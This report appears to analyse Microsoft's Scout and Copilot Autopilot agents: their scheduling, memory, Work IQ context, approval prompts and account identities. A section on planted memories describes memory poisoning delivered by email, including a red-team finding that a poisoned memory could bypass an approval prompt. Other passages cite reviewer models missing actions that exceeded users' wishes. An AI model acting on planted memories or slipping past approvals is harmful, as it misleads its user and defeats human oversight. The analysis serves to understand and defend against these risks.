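Sutheesh, who likes the product, calls heartbeat and automations the main difference between Scout and a chat assistant. Administrators can switch off either one for a whole organisation. He says disabling automations turns Scout "from an Autopilot back into a desktop assistant".

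### When the computer is asleep or offline

Microsoft's overview of Scout says heartbeat check-ins run prompts "while you're away". Sutheesh reports that in the June app they ran only while the device was awake and the user was signed in to Scout. The Heartbeat panel points users to "sleep prevention settings", and Sutheesh advises anyone who wants checks to run while they are away to keep the computer awake.

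If a user's laptop sleeps through a one-hour lunch and a two-hour meeting, heartbeat misses 12 of its 36 checks, probably when the user most needs Scout to watch the inbox.

Microsoft's FAQ explains how Scout resumes work after a lost connection, but it doesn't cover a check that was due while the computer slept. A missed heartbeat hardly matters, since another will follow within two hours at most during working hours, but a missed weekly automation matters a great deal. If the laptop is closed at 9 AM on Monday, when a task is due, Scout might run the task when the user opens the laptop or wait until the following Monday. Anyone who relies on a weekly report can check the automation's history to find out.

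### Goals in Copilot Autopilot

Copilot Autopilot runs in the cloud, so closing the laptop no longer stops it. Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that a private preview was due at the end of September, before the November rollout.

The bigger change is that the user now gives the agent a goal, whereas in June the user wrote an instruction and chose when to run it. According to Microsoft's November introduction to Autopilot, the user picks a name and an appearance for the agent, then chooses from a list of suggested goals. Autopilot examines the user's commitments, collaborators and work patterns, proposes a plan, and starts once the user approves it.

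Microsoft distinguishes goals from routines. A routine, such as sending a daily status email about a product launch, is close to a June automation. A goal is an outcome the agent should keep working toward, such as "keeping a procurement process on track". For something similar in the June app, a user might have written one automation to look for suppliers' replies every morning, another to watch for missed deliveries, and a one-time reminder before the purchase order was due. Autopilot is supposed to work out these steps from a single sentence. When a decision belongs to the user, such as approving a delivery, it flags the decision and lists the available actions.

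Quickenden describes this as giving the agent a continuing responsibility, which it can pursue over days or weeks. His example is "Keep me on top of the things that need my attention this week." Copilot Chat would respond with a summary, while Autopilot could follow events through the week, prepare materials, and come back when it needs a decision. He wrote this the day after the rollout began, as a description of what the product could do, and doesn't report trying it for a week.

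Goals bring Autopilot much closer to how it was described at the June launch, because the agent now chooses many of the steps. They also make its behaviour harder to check. A user can easily tell whether a 9 AM report arrived, but will find it much harder to tell whether an agent responsible for a procurement process failed to chase a supplier when it should have.

Microsoft has published less about how Autopilot decides when to act than it did about Scout's timers. Its introduction describes an agent that "watches for updates in your channels" and follows up on conversations, but doesn't give a checking interval or a rule for what triggers a run. Autopilot may check at intervals, as Scout did, or Microsoft 365 may alert it whenever a message arrives. Alerts would remove most of the waiting in the table above. It is also unclear whether Autopilot acts on a Friday evening email that evening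 or waits until Monday, though the cloud service is running throughout.

One clear trigger is a colleague mentioning Autopilot by name in a Teams conversation, which prompts it to join in and draft a document or book a call. This means people other than its user can set it to work, at times the user didn't choose.

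## What Scout remembers and how it adapts to its user

Users of the June preview had to write the prompts that heartbeat repeated, but they didn't have to tell Scout what to remember. It saved facts about them while they worked and could use those facts weeks later. This was one of four ways in which Scout could adjust to a user:

| Source | What it contains | Who creates it | How the user can remove it |
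|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Preferences, decisions and background | Scout, usually unasked | Delete entries in the settings |
| Session history | Past conversations with Scout | The app, automatically | Set old sessions to delete automatically |
| Skills | Instructions for one kind of task | Microsoft or the user | Delete the file, or switch off a bundled skill |
| Work IQ | Context from email, calendars, chats and documents | The user and their colleagues, in the course of their work | Switch off the Work IQ tools |

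None of the four retrains the language model. Training changes the numbers inside a model and so affects everything it writes afterwards. Scout instead leaves the model unchanged and adds text to its input. According to Sutheesh, the default model in the app in June was Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic sells that model to many customers, so any information Scout had about him had to come from outside the model.

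Microsoft's FAQ also states that Scout "doesn't use your data to train AI models". That promise doesn't cover requests to the model, which go through GitHub Copilot under separate terms and sometimes on to other companies. A customer who wants the same assurance about those requests has to check GitHub's terms and the model supplier's. Microsoft does use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to improve Scout for all customers, but not to adapt it to the person who gave the rating.

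### How a memory forms

Microsoft says in its user guide that Scout "proactively saves important information as you work". The guide has no rule for what counts as important, so that judgement presumably falls to the model.

Suppose a user asks Scout to find an hour for a budget review. She turns down 8:30 and mentions that she takes her children to school until 9:15. Scout finds a later slot and may save a line such as "Not available before 9:15 on school days".

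Scout tags each memory with its origin. The tag "session-inferred" marks memories that Scout drew from a conversation with its user, and "external" marks those that come from emails, web pages and messages. Microsoft doesn't define the third tag, "imported", though the name suggests memories that the user has brought in from elsewhere.

On Thursday the user opens a new conversation and asks for a call with a supplier. The model retains nothing from Monday, so the app has to send the saved line as text with her request. The app might send every memory each time or search for the relevant ones. Either method would work with a small collection. Sutheesh's settings page showed six memories, and his model could process about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Six is not many for someone who had used the app since it was called Clawpilot, but Scout may be selective about what it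 saves, or he may have deleted some.

The origin tag affects how Scout uses a memory. If a supplier's email gives a new address for invoices and Scout saves it, the memory should count as external. Scout treats external memories as information, not as instructions, and checks with the user before acting on them. Nobody is there to answer during a heartbeat run, so Scout should skip the action, as it does with other actions that need approval.

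Some memories would be hard to tag. If the user asks for a summary of the supplier's email and then discusses it with Scout, a memory of the new address could reasonably be tagged as session-inferred or external. Only the external tag triggers the extra check, so a memory wrongly tagged as session-inferred would skip it without the user noticing.

### Correcting and deleting memories

A user can open the settings, select "View memories" and delete any entry. Microsoft's guide doesn't mention editing entries, so correcting one probably means deleting it and telling Scout the right version. Microsoft also accepts formal requests to access, correct, delete or transfer personal data.

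By default, Scout synchronises memories through Microsoft's cloud to make them available on the user's other devices. Sutheesh recommends keeping synchronisation on for most people and considering local-only storage for those who handle highly sensitive data, since a memory may include excerpts from their prompts. Users can export their memories unless an administrator disables this to keep confidential information inside the company.

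An outdated memory is harder to notice than one that was wrong from the start. When the school holidays start, the user in the example is free at 8:30 again, but the saved line may still keep Scout from suggesting early meetings. She would see fewer suggested times and might not guess why. The guide lists no expiry date for memories, so it is worth reading the list occasionally, which takes less than a minute with six entries.

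Microsoft hasn't published how often Scout recalls the right memory or replaces an old preference with a new one. According to the FAQ, Microsoft evaluates task completion, response quality, user feedback, and safety and compliance. A memory failure might lower the first three scores, but they wouldn't show that memory was the cause.

### Planted memories

Microsoft uses the term "memory poisoning" in a summary of its security findings for attacks that place content where an agent will remember it. A false memory can affect the agent long after the message that carried it arrives. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had observed email as the main route. The team also found that a policy stored in a poisoned memory could bypass an approval prompt.

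That last finding matters for Scout because its main protection against acting on an external memory is asking the user. If a false memory can change when an agent asks, that protection is weaker than it looks. But these findings concern AI agents in general, and the summary includes no report of a successful attack on Scout.

It also doesn't give a rate for how often attempts to plant memories succeed or how long those memories last. Four techniques other than memory poisoning made up about 90% of the attack activity Microsoft observed against AI systems on Azure, its cloud platform. Malicious links alone accounted for 52%, while "tool and agent abuse", at 12%, might include some cases of memory poisoning. Memory poisoning was probably a small share of attacks, but each success could do more lasting harm than a bad link that someone clicks once.

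A user who finds a suspicious email should delete it and also check the memory list. Unfamiliar entries tagged as external deserve the most attention, but tagging is difficult, so the other entries need checking too.

### Past conversations

Scout keeps its conversations with the user and can search them. Microsoft's example queries include "What did I work on last week?" and "How did I handle authentication in the previous project?"

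A saved memory usually records a conclusion without the discussion behind it, which stays in the session. For example, Scout might remember that a team chose one supplier over another. If the rejected supplier later cuts its price, the user needs the old session to see how much price mattered in the decision.

Sutheesh found that Scout never deletes sessions by default. He suggests setting a time limit that matches the organisation's retention policy, and gives 30, 60 and 90 days as common choices. A short limit reduces what a thief or a court could obtain, but it also leaves less history to search.

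Deleting a session may not delete the memories Scout drew from it, since the app has separate controls for each. In Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft, saved memories remain after the user deletes the chat they came from. A Scout user who wants a fact gone may therefore need to delete both the session and any memories that contain it.

### Where Microsoft stores the memories, and who can search them

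In the June preview, Microsoft stored Scout's session and memory data in the user's OneDrive, inside the employer's tenant. The employer's usual OneDrive controls applied, with no exemption for Scout's memories. These controls included the employer's settings in Purview, Microsoft's software for data protection and record-keeping. Purview's eDiscovery feature lets an organisation search employees' data for a lawsuit or an investigation, so employers can probably search Scout's memories too.

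Automation instructions and the output of MCP servers stayed on the user's computer, where Microsoft's data protection agreement for Microsoft 365 didn't apply. When Scout recalled a memory, it also sent the text through GitHub Copilot. Microsoft warns in its FAQ that its commitments on data location, retention and eDiscovery don't cover that processing. Even if a company stored its memories in Europe, Scout could therefore send their text elsewhere when recalling them.

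Microsoft has published more about memory in Copilot, the assistant whose app now includes Scout's successor. Copilot's memory is a separate system from the one in the June preview. It keeps saved memories and details inferred from chats in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, with different rules for each kind:

| Copilot memory | How long it lasts | If someone switches the feature off |
|---|---|---|
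| Custom instructions, which the user writes | No stated limit | Copilot stops using them but keeps them |
| Saved memories | Until the user deletes them | Copilot stops using them but keeps them |
| Details inferred from chat history | Copilot may update or discard them; they disappear within seven days if the user deletes every chat that contained them | Copilot deletes them after 30 days |

Administrators can search, export and delete saved and inferred memories, but they can't search custom instructions or restrict what kinds of information Copilot remembers. Purview doesn't log memory actions, so an investigator may find a memory but no log entry showing when Copilot created it. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a Microsoft guide from May, lists memories alongside prompts and responses as data an organisation may need to collect.

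According to Microsoft, deleting a conversation through eDiscovery leaves the related memory in place, just as when users delete conversations themselves. For a long time, memories also remained when a company set Purview to delete Copilot chats automatically, for example after three months.

In August, Microsoft's roadmap entry *RM569612* (2026) announced a way to preserve earlier versions of memories for investigations. By 4 October, *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* (Asböck, 2026) reported that retention policies covered memory and kept previous versions of edited or deleted items for a set period. *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* (Redmond, 2026) adds that Microsoft was separating the retention rules for Copilot conversations from those for Teams.

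The new policies help an employer that has to reconstruct what Copilot had in memory on a given date. An employer can also keep a copy of a memory after the user deletes it. The memory disappears from the user's list either way, so the list doesn't show whether a copy remains.

It isn't clear which of these rules apply to Copilot Autopilot. Microsoft (2026) says in its October round-up of new Copilot features that Autopilot has "persistent context and memory" and its own account, mailbox and files, but doesn't say where the memory is stored. Microsoft might keep it in the user's OneDrive (as it did in June), in the user's mailbox with Copilot's memories, or in the agent's own mailbox. An employer preparing a legal search would need to know where it is, and so would an employee trying to find out what the agent has saved about them.

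### What Work IQ adds

To find out why a product launch is late, Scout needs the organisation's records rather than a memory that the user is busy before 9:15. It can query those records through Work IQ. Microsoft's sample questions include "What did John say about the product deadline across all channels?"

Work IQ searches email, calendars, Teams and documents, uses an AI model to identify what is relevant, and returns a combined answer. An ordinary keyword search for "John" and "deadline" returns a list of messages and files for the user to read, and it may miss a message in which John wrote only "we'll need another two weeks". In principle, Work IQ can connect that message to the deadline.

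The user can switch Work IQ off separately. Scout can then still read individual emails, but it is less able to piece together a project from them.

The drawback of a finished answer is that it doesn't show what Work IQ left out. With a list of search results, the user can see that they have read only five of 40 messages. If Work IQ missed the message in which John withdrew his request for two more weeks, the answer could be well written but wrong. For an important decision, the user should ask Scout for the original messages.

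Microsoft makes larger claims for Work IQ than its user guide does. Charles Lamanna, the executive vice president in charge of Copilot and agents, called it the layer that "understands your data, your tools, and your organization". *Microsoft Scout and the Agentic Upgrade Coming to Teams and M365* (Law, 2026) reported that Scout uses Work IQ to track whom a user works with, which projects are active and where decisions are stalling. According to the guide to the June app, Scout sends Work IQ a question and gets an answer.

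In November, Spataro argued that a model with access to Microsoft 365 also has to identify what it can ignore. He claimed that Work IQ gives accurate, efficient answers that "traditional APIs can't match". An API is a connection through which one program requests data from another. Spataro cited the 90 billion emails and 15 billion Teams messages that customers add to Microsoft 365 every week. That volume makes selection important, but it isn't evidence that Work IQ selects well. Testing that would require people to compare its answers with a complete set of the relevant messages.

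Microsoft opened Work IQ's APIs to outside developers on 16 June, so another company's agent can use the same context as Scout if the customer allows it. Competitors may find it easier to match Scout's knowledge of an organisation than its memories of one employee.

Copilot Autopilot can also draw on Work IQ. During setup, Microsoft has it map the user's work, which could save a new user weeks of explaining their job. But a user who approves the resulting plan may still miss errors in the map. The plan may reveal that Autopilot has mistaken a former project for a current one, but it could look right even if Autopilot has ranked a colleague too low.

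Microsoft is also making Work IQ and memory less distinct. On 18 November 2026, it published *The End of Starting Over*, which presents updates to memory as part of Work IQ. The aim is that people won't have to keep explaining their role to an assistant. In the June app, a user could tell a saved memory from a fresh search by looking at the memory list. With a combined system, it may be harder to find out what an assistant's statement is based on.

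### Colleagues who never chose to take part

When Scout saves a memory from an email, the sender may not know that the recipient uses an agent. The June guide explains how the user can review and delete that memory, but it describes no way for the sender to do so.

Copilot has a feature called communication memory, which uses AI to summarise a user's emails, chats and meeting transcripts and keeps the highlights for later. According to Microsoft's notice to customers, which itelio reproduced as *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025), the feature is on by default and Copilot would first use it for "people-related questions". The rollout began in September 2025, and Microsoft expected to finish it by the end of December 2026.

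The first version of the notice confused customers, some of whom thought it was about the memories that users save in Copilot. Microsoft reissued it on 29 August 2025. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Explains the Differences Between Copilot Memories* (2025), Microsoft did this in response to customer feedback and because the feature required new processing of user data.

Each user's communication memory is private to that user. Microsoft acknowledges that the summaries may be inaccurate and provides links to the original messages so the user can check them. To delete a memory, even an inaccurate one, the user has to delete the message it came from, which may be something they need to keep, such as a contract.

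The colleague in the summary has fewer options. For example, Priya might tell a teammate in March that she has too much work. When the teammate asks Copilot in September who could take on a new project, Copilot might leave her out. The teammate could check the source, but Priya can't see or correct the summary, and she may never learn that it affected the answer. If she told her teammate by email, deleting her own copy wouldn't remove her teammate's, and the memory lasts as long as that copy does.

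Copilot can bring up Priya's passing complaint without anyone looking for it, and without the tone or circumstances that made it minor. The teammate could already have remembered her message or searched for it, but people tend to forget such complaints and have to think of searching for them.

In October 2026 Microsoft added Work Insights, which learns from similar material. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) reports that administrators and users can only turn the whole personalisation setting on or off, though administrators can do this for particular groups of employees. An employer that wants to exclude messages about illness or pay, for example, therefore has to give up the rest of Copilot's memory for those employees.

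Microsoft presents communication memory and Work Insights as Copilot features and hasn't specified whether Autopilot uses either. Autopilot plausibly could, since it connects to Work IQ. This matters more for an agent than for a chat assistant, because an agent could act on a mistaken summary of a colleague before its user has read it.

### Habits, trust and the cost of leaving

Shahine expects Scout's adaptation to come mainly from users. In TechCrunch's *Microsoft launches Scout, an OpenClaw-inspired personal assistant* (2026), he said that everyone has quirks in how they work and that "people are codifying those patterns into memories and skills". He argued that this helps the agent understand its user better and gives it "more agency". He thought the skills people wrote themselves would be more valuable than those that came with the product.

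In the June app, Scout didn't automatically gain more freedom to act as it stored more memories. The user had to grant it, for instance by choosing "Always allow" when Scout asked for permission to do something. Shahine's argument therefore depends on users becoming more confident in Scout as it learns more about them. Some of that confidence would be misplaced, because learning how a user likes a weekly report laid out doesn't show that Scout can safely email clients unsupervised.

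The same article and InternetUA's Ukrainian version of it object that the more effort people put into training an assistant, the harder it is to give up. The article describes the same effect in consumer AI products. Microsoft had a commercial interest in making Scout hard to give up, as the "Make people addicted" phase of its internal pilot suggests. Still, an assistant that learned nothing would be easy to leave mainly because it would be less useful. Whether users are trapped depends on how much of what Scout has learned they can take with them when they leave.

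Skills are the easiest part to move because their format is open. A skill that explains how to structure a report should work in many other agents, but one that relies on Scout's Outlook tools will need changes.

It is less certain that users could move their memories to another assistant. They can get a copy through Scout's export feature or a data portability request to Microsoft. But the other assistant would need to understand the file, and a note such as "use the usual format" means little without the sessions that explain it. A user could retype six short memories in a few minutes, but having several hundred would be a real obstacle.

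Users may have less control than their employer over what they have built up in Scout, and some of it is hard to take elsewhere. Their approval settings are specific to Scout, and the context in Work IQ depends on access to the employer's data. An employee who changes jobs will normally lose that access, along with the work OneDrive that holds the memories. An employer can also disable memory export for good security reasons, but this stops departing staff from taking even harmless notes about how they like to work.

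Scout users could face the problem even if they stay with Microsoft. Copilot Autopilot examines their work afresh, and Microsoft's setup instructions don't include a step for importing memories from Scout. Anyone who spent the summer training the desktop app should export its memories before removing it.

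## When Scout needs a person's approval

In the June preview, Scout's permission settings determined what it could do without asking, no matter how much it had learned about its user. In its launch post, Microsoft wrote only that sensitive actions "can require a human to sign off before they proceed", but the documentation for the desktop app is more specific.

### Commands, folders and tools

Scout sorts shell commands into three tiers. Microsoft's user guide gives examples of each:

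| Tier | What Scout does | Example | What the example would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | Runs the command without asking | `ls` | List the files in a folder |
| Prompt | Shows the exact command and waits | `npm install` | Download and install program code |
| Deny | Refuses to run the command | `rm -rf /` | Delete everything on the computer |

Most commands in the first tier only read information. The middle tier includes commands that write files or use the network, such as `curl`, which can fetch data from a website or send data to one.

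Reading a file can still expose confidential information, because its contents may go to the language model. Users can therefore mark a file or folder, such as one containing payroll records, as sensitive. Scout then needs explicit approval to read or change anything there, even with a command that normally doesn't need it.

Users can also write their own patterns for commands that Scout should always run or always block. One of Microsoft's examples of an allowed pattern is `python *.py`. The asterisk stands for any name, so Scout could run any Python program in the folder without asking, including one it had just written. That program could delete or upload files. Microsoft doesn't specify whether Scout checks a program's contents before running it under such a pattern.

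Outside the shell, Scout pauses before a sensitive action and shows the user what it plans to do. Sending an email and posting in Teams count as sensitive actions, but Microsoft's FAQ doesn't list them all. Declining a meeting presumably counts too, since it sends a response to someone else. Scout may or may not ask before moving 200 newsletters to an archive folder, which affects only the user's mailbox.

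Four switches turn off whole groups of tools: file access, the shell, the browser and Work IQ. A switch is safer than an approval prompt because there is no prompt for the user to misread. But none of the four covers the tools that send email and manage the calendar directly. A user who has connected those services and switched off Work IQ still relies on approval prompts to stop a bad email.

Employers can make Scout ask before every action through a policy called ForcePrompt, according to the blog draft notes Field Journal. The blog recommends the policy for banks, health services and public bodies, but not for a company's first trial with three to ten people. Its author, who uses Scout heavily, lets it proceed without asking only for low-risk reading on his own computer.

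### Approve, Always allow and Deny

When Scout asks for permission, the user has three choices. "Approve" lets the action go ahead, and "Deny" blocks it. "Always allow" approves the action and adds its pattern to the auto-approve list, so Scout won't ask about matching actions again.

Each click on "Always allow" removes some future prompts, and Microsoft's guides mention no expiry date for these approvals. Suppose that over a month a user clicks it for a command that reads sales figures from a database, one that saves them in a spreadsheet, and one that uploads the spreadsheet to a supplier's website, each time for a good reason. Scout can now do all three in a row without asking, although she never considered whether it should send sales figures to a supplier unsupervised.

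The effect of "Always allow" also depends on which actions Scout treats as matching. If the user clicks it on an email to Alex, the permission might cover only other emails to Alex, or emails to anyone. Microsoft doesn't explain which, so it is safer to use "Approve" for anything other people will receive.

A shorter-lived permission would avoid some of this. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM570434* (2026) describes one for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents. A person will be able to approve an action once, approve it for the session, or deny it. The entry listed the feature as in development on 1 September. In Scout, a session option would let someone work through a batch of expenses without constant prompts, and the prompts would return for the next job.

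### When nobody is there to ask

Heartbeat has its own permission policy. In the user guide, Microsoft describes it as "typically more restrictive" and lists three rules:

- Scout skips actions that would normally need approval.
- It counts tentative calendar events as busy.
- Its outgoing messages contain only generic content and no private data.

Automations also run under a stricter policy than conversations, but Microsoft details the rules only for heartbeat. The user can change that policy in the heartbeat panel.

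The third rule probably matters only once a user has changed the policy to let heartbeat send messages, because sending an email normally needs approval and the first rule tells heartbeat to skip anything that does. Microsoft doesn't define "generic". "I'll reply this afternoon" would presumably qualify, but a message that mentions a price or a medical reason would not. If the language model decides what counts as generic, the third rule is less dependable than skipping the email.

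Heartbeat may also be incompatible with ForcePrompt. If ForcePrompt requires approval for every action and heartbeat skips actions that need approval, heartbeat can't even read the inbox. An organisation that wants a person to approve every step may have to do without background work.

### One request, handled twice

Suppose a client, Maria, emails to ask whether a call can move to Thursday at 2 PM and why the user cancelled last week. The calendar shows a tentative training session at that time and sick leave last week.

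The user is at her desk and types "Answer Maria, and accept the new time if I'm free." Scout reads the email and the calendar, then asks about the training session, and she says it doesn't matter. Scout drafts a reply that accepts the new time and explains that she was ill, and shows it to her before sending. She would rather not discuss her health with a client, so she clicks "Deny", asks for a version that doesn't mention the illness, and approves the second draft, which Scout sends. This takes her perhaps a minute.

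Now suppose the user is travelling, with her computer awake at the office, and heartbeat has the standing prompt "Answer requests to move meetings, and accept if I'm free." The rules in the guide should produce these results:

| Step | User present | Heartbeat with the rules above | Heartbeat if she has let it send email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative training session | Scout asks about it | Counts as busy | Counts as busy |
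| Reply to Maria | Scout shows a draft and waits | Scout skips it | Scout sends one without private details |
| What Maria receives | An acceptance | Nothing | Perhaps "Thanks, I'll confirm a time soon" |

With the standard rules, nothing goes wrong, but Maria is still waiting when the user gets back. The guide doesn't mention Scout keeping a draft for later, so the user may have to start again. With permission to send, Scout might politely put Maria off, or tell her that Thursday is taken when the user would happily have skipped the training. Counting tentative events as busy prevents double bookings, but it also means turning down some times that would have worked.

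### How often an agent should ask

An approval prompt is worthwhile when checking an action takes much less time than doing it. If a reply takes two minutes to write and 20 seconds to check, the user saves 100 seconds even though Scout asks first. Archiving an email takes about two seconds, so checking a prompt would take longer than archiving it by hand.

An agent that asks for approval too rarely can do more harm, but asking only helps if the person reads what they approve. Suppose Scout drafts 20 emails a day and one in 100 contains a serious mistake. Over 250 working days, that makes 5,000 emails and 50 serious mistakes. A careful reader who catches nine in ten mistakes lets five through. Someone who clicks "Approve" without reading spends time clicking and still lets through all 50, as many as if Scout had never asked.

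These numbers are invented to illustrate why adding more prompts can backfire. If most of the extra prompts are about trivial actions, people may stop reading the prompts. The best actions to ask about are hard to undo and easy to judge, such as sending an email to a client.

When Scout asks for approval to run a shell command, it shows the exact command. This helps a programmer, but not an office worker who asked for a Word memo and sees a line of PowerShell. That person can click "Deny" and lose the memo, or click "Approve" without understanding the command.

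### What users do with approval prompts

Microsoft's guides to Scout don't report how often people approve its requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks for permission in a similar way. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and warned that people who approve so many eventually stop paying close attention.

The 93% approval figure doesn't show whether users had stopped reading the requests. If 93% of the requests were sensible, a perfectly careful user would approve the same share. To find out, researchers would have to include some harmful requests and count how many people approved them.

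Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it before they become experienced.

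Scout's users could supervise it in the same way during a conversation, since Microsoft lets them watch each step and pause or cancel the work. This doesn't help with heartbeat, where the user may be away when something goes wrong. Programmers can also usually reverse a bad change to their code, but an office worker can't take back an email that a client has read. Claude Code's figures are good evidence that people tire of approval prompts, but weaker evidence that office workers can safely do without them.

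Designers have tried several ways to make agents ask for approval less often, or to make people more attentive when they do. One is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it needs less supervision because it can reach less. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. Sandboxing suits programming better than email, because an email has to leave the sandbox to reach its recipient.

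Another approach, used in Claude Code's auto mode, is to have a second AI model review actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed 17% of a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. It is better than a person who approves everything, but would be a poor replacement for one who reads carefully.

Microsoft has tried labelling prompts by risk in Copilot Cowork, its agent for single delegated tasks. Cowork asks for approval before it sends an email, posts in Teams or schedules a meeting, and its prompts for medium- and high-risk actions show a risk level (Microsoft, 2026). The labels could help people decide which prompts to check carefully. They could also make people careless about prompts without a label, so they work only if Cowork rates risk accurately.

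### Approval in Copilot Autopilot

Copilot Autopilot asks for consent earlier than Scout did, because the user approves a plan before work starts. In June, clicking "Approve" in Scout authorized one action that the user could see in full. Approving a plan may authorize weeks of work, including steps that Autopilot hasn't worked out yet.

Scout still asks the user to make some decisions, such as whether to submit the expense report in Microsoft's November demonstration. Microsoft hasn't published a list of actions that always need approval, though it published a partial one for the June app.

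Administrators can now set whether the agent's actions "auto-approve". Microsoft's introduction doesn't explain which actions the setting covers, what the default is, or whether an employee can still choose to be asked. Employees need to know, because a colleague who receives a bad message from someone's Autopilot will probably blame that person, even if an administrator turned off the prompts.

Microsoft showed a different form of approval at Ignite, in which the user reviews and edits a batch of prepared work, in this case a queue of 40 drafted Teams replies. Quickenden took the demonstration to mean that the agent does more of the preparation while people concentrate on decisions.

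For Maria's email, a queue would have worked better than either version of heartbeat. Autopilot could have prepared the reply while the user was away and left it for her to finish, without sending anything or abandoning the job. She could also have deleted the sentence about her illness herself, which is quicker than rejecting the draft and asking for another.

A queue also lets people choose when to deal with approvals instead of stopping work for each one. But checking 40 replies at 20 seconds each takes over 13 minutes, and many people will read the later ones less carefully. Putting the important replies first helps if Autopilot ranks them correctly. But it could put a client's routine-looking question about a contract near the bottom, where a tired user is most likely to approve a wrong answer.

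Quickenden doesn't report how many of the 40 drafts needed changes, or whether the user could send them all with one click. A "send all" button would save the most time, but it would also make it easy to send 40 messages without reading any of them.

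## Whose identity and access rights Scout uses

In June, Microsoft described Scout both as working through its user's account and as having an account of its own. The account Scout uses determines which files and mailboxes it can open, and the emails it drafts go out from that account once the user approves them.

### Two ways to give an agent access

Companies that use Microsoft 365 keep their staff accounts in Entra, Microsoft's directory service. Entra verifies who is signing in, and services such as SharePoint then check what that account may open.

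An agent that works through its user's account has delegated access. When the user signs in, Entra gives the agent's program a token, a temporary pass, so the program doesn't handle the password. The program can then do only what both it and the user have permission to do. For example, if Dana can open 4,000 files and her employer allows the program to read files but not delete them, the agent can read all 4,000 but can't delete any.

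This limit is weaker if the agent also controls a browser where Dana is signed in. A website can't easily distinguish the agent's clicks from hers, so the agent can do almost anything on the site that she can.

An agent with its own account starts with little access, much like a new employee. If Dana shared 30 files with it, it couldn't open the other 3,970. It could also gain access that Dana lacks, for example if an administrator added it to a group for senior managers. Lobster, Shahine's family assistant, had its own accounts.

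| | The agent uses Dana's login | The agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | What Dana can reach, within the program's limits | What people have opened to the agent's account |
| Whose name is in the log | Dana's, perhaps with the program's name | The agent's |
| How to stop it | Block the program, or lock Dana out too | Disable the agent's account |
| If Dana leaves the company | It loses access when her account closes | Its account may remain until somebody closes it |

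Suppose the log shows that Dana's account downloaded 300 customer records at 2 AM. If her agent uses her login, an investigator has to work out whether Dana, the agent or a thief with her password did it. The program name in the log might show who did it, but not if the agent used her browser.

A separate account lets the investigator answer that question faster, but it doesn't show why the agent requested the records. Dana may have asked for them, a scheduled task may have required them, or someone may have tricked the agent with an email. To find out, the investigator also needs a record of the agent's instructions.

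### The June preview used the employee's account

In its launch post, Microsoft wrote that each agent has its own "governed Entra identity" rather than a shared, anonymous service account. Service accounts are for programs rather than people, and when several programs share one, the log doesn't show which one acted. Microsoft also promised to limit the agent's credentials to the task and keep them out of logs.

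In the desktop app that customers could install in June, by contrast, users signed in with their own Microsoft 365 credentials, and Scout could reach only the services and data that their accounts could, according to Microsoft's FAQ. A notice to administrators, which itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reproduces, also states that the app "uses the user's identity to operate", but it introduces Scout as the first of a category of agents "with their own identity".

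The two statements are consistent if the separate identity belonged to the full product, which was to run partly in the cloud. Microsoft called the desktop app an "early" experience in its launch post. In *Microsoft embraces OpenClaw*, Heath (2026) likewise treated the OpenClaw-powered version as a wider release due later that summer.

So the launch post's present tense was misleading. After an incident, an administrator who relied on the post might have searched the directory for Scout's account and found only the employee's.

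### Autopilot's identity and its user's data

According to Microsoft's November introduction, each Copilot Autopilot does have its own identity in Agent 365, the company's system for registering and governing agents. Microsoft describes the identities it gives agents in Entra as distinct from those of users and apps, so an administrator can write rules for agents without affecting users or apps.

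Such an account can look much like an employee's. *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport* (Heil, 2026) describes Copilot Studio agents that can have a Microsoft 365 account, a directory profile and a place in the organisation chart. Their access to Teams and Outlook has set limits. Autopilot may not have all of these, though according to Microsoft's October round-up it has an account, a mailbox and files.

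In Microsoft's demonstration, however, Autopilot collects receipts for an expense report from the user's mailbox rather than its own, so it must also have some access to the user's data. Microsoft hasn't explained whether Autopilot has delegated access or its account has permission to open the user's mailbox.

The choice would matter if Dana moved from finance to marketing and her employer removed her access to the finance files. An agent with delegated access would lose access when she did. An agent whose own account had permission to open the files could keep reading them and telling Dana about them until somebody noticed.

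With delegated access, a useful log entry would name both the agent and the person it acted for. Microsoft seemed to have this in mind in June, when it promised that customers would know "precisely whose authority it carried".

### A colleague asks about a private file

Suppose Dana keeps a reorganisation plan in her OneDrive and hasn't shared it with any other employee. Tom, a colleague, wants to know which teams it affects.

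With the June app, Tom could ask only Dana. If she told Scout to answer him, Scout could open the plan because she can. It would normally show her the reply before posting it, so she could click "Deny" if the reply gave away too much. But if she had earlier clicked "Always allow" for Teams messages and that permission covered this one, nobody would check the reply before Scout posted it.

Autopilot can take part in a Teams conversation, so Tom can mention it by name in a thread with six people and put the question to it directly. The answer then depends on whose access rights it applies:

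| Whose rights count | Can Autopilot use the plan? | What Tom would get |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's | Yes | The list of teams, unless another rule prevents it |
| Autopilot's | Only if Dana has shared the plan with it | The list or a refusal |
| Tom's | No | A refusal |
| Everyone's in the thread | No | A refusal |

Microsoft promises that Autopilot stays within the tenant's security boundary and "respects the permissions and guardrails your organization sets". Dana and Tom work for the same company, so the boundary doesn't separate them. The promise about permissions could describe any of the four rows, because Autopilot follows someone's permissions in each.

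Giving Autopilot its own identity doesn't solve this either. Dana will probably share the plan with Autopilot to get help with it, and then Autopilot's account will have permission to open it no matter who is asking.

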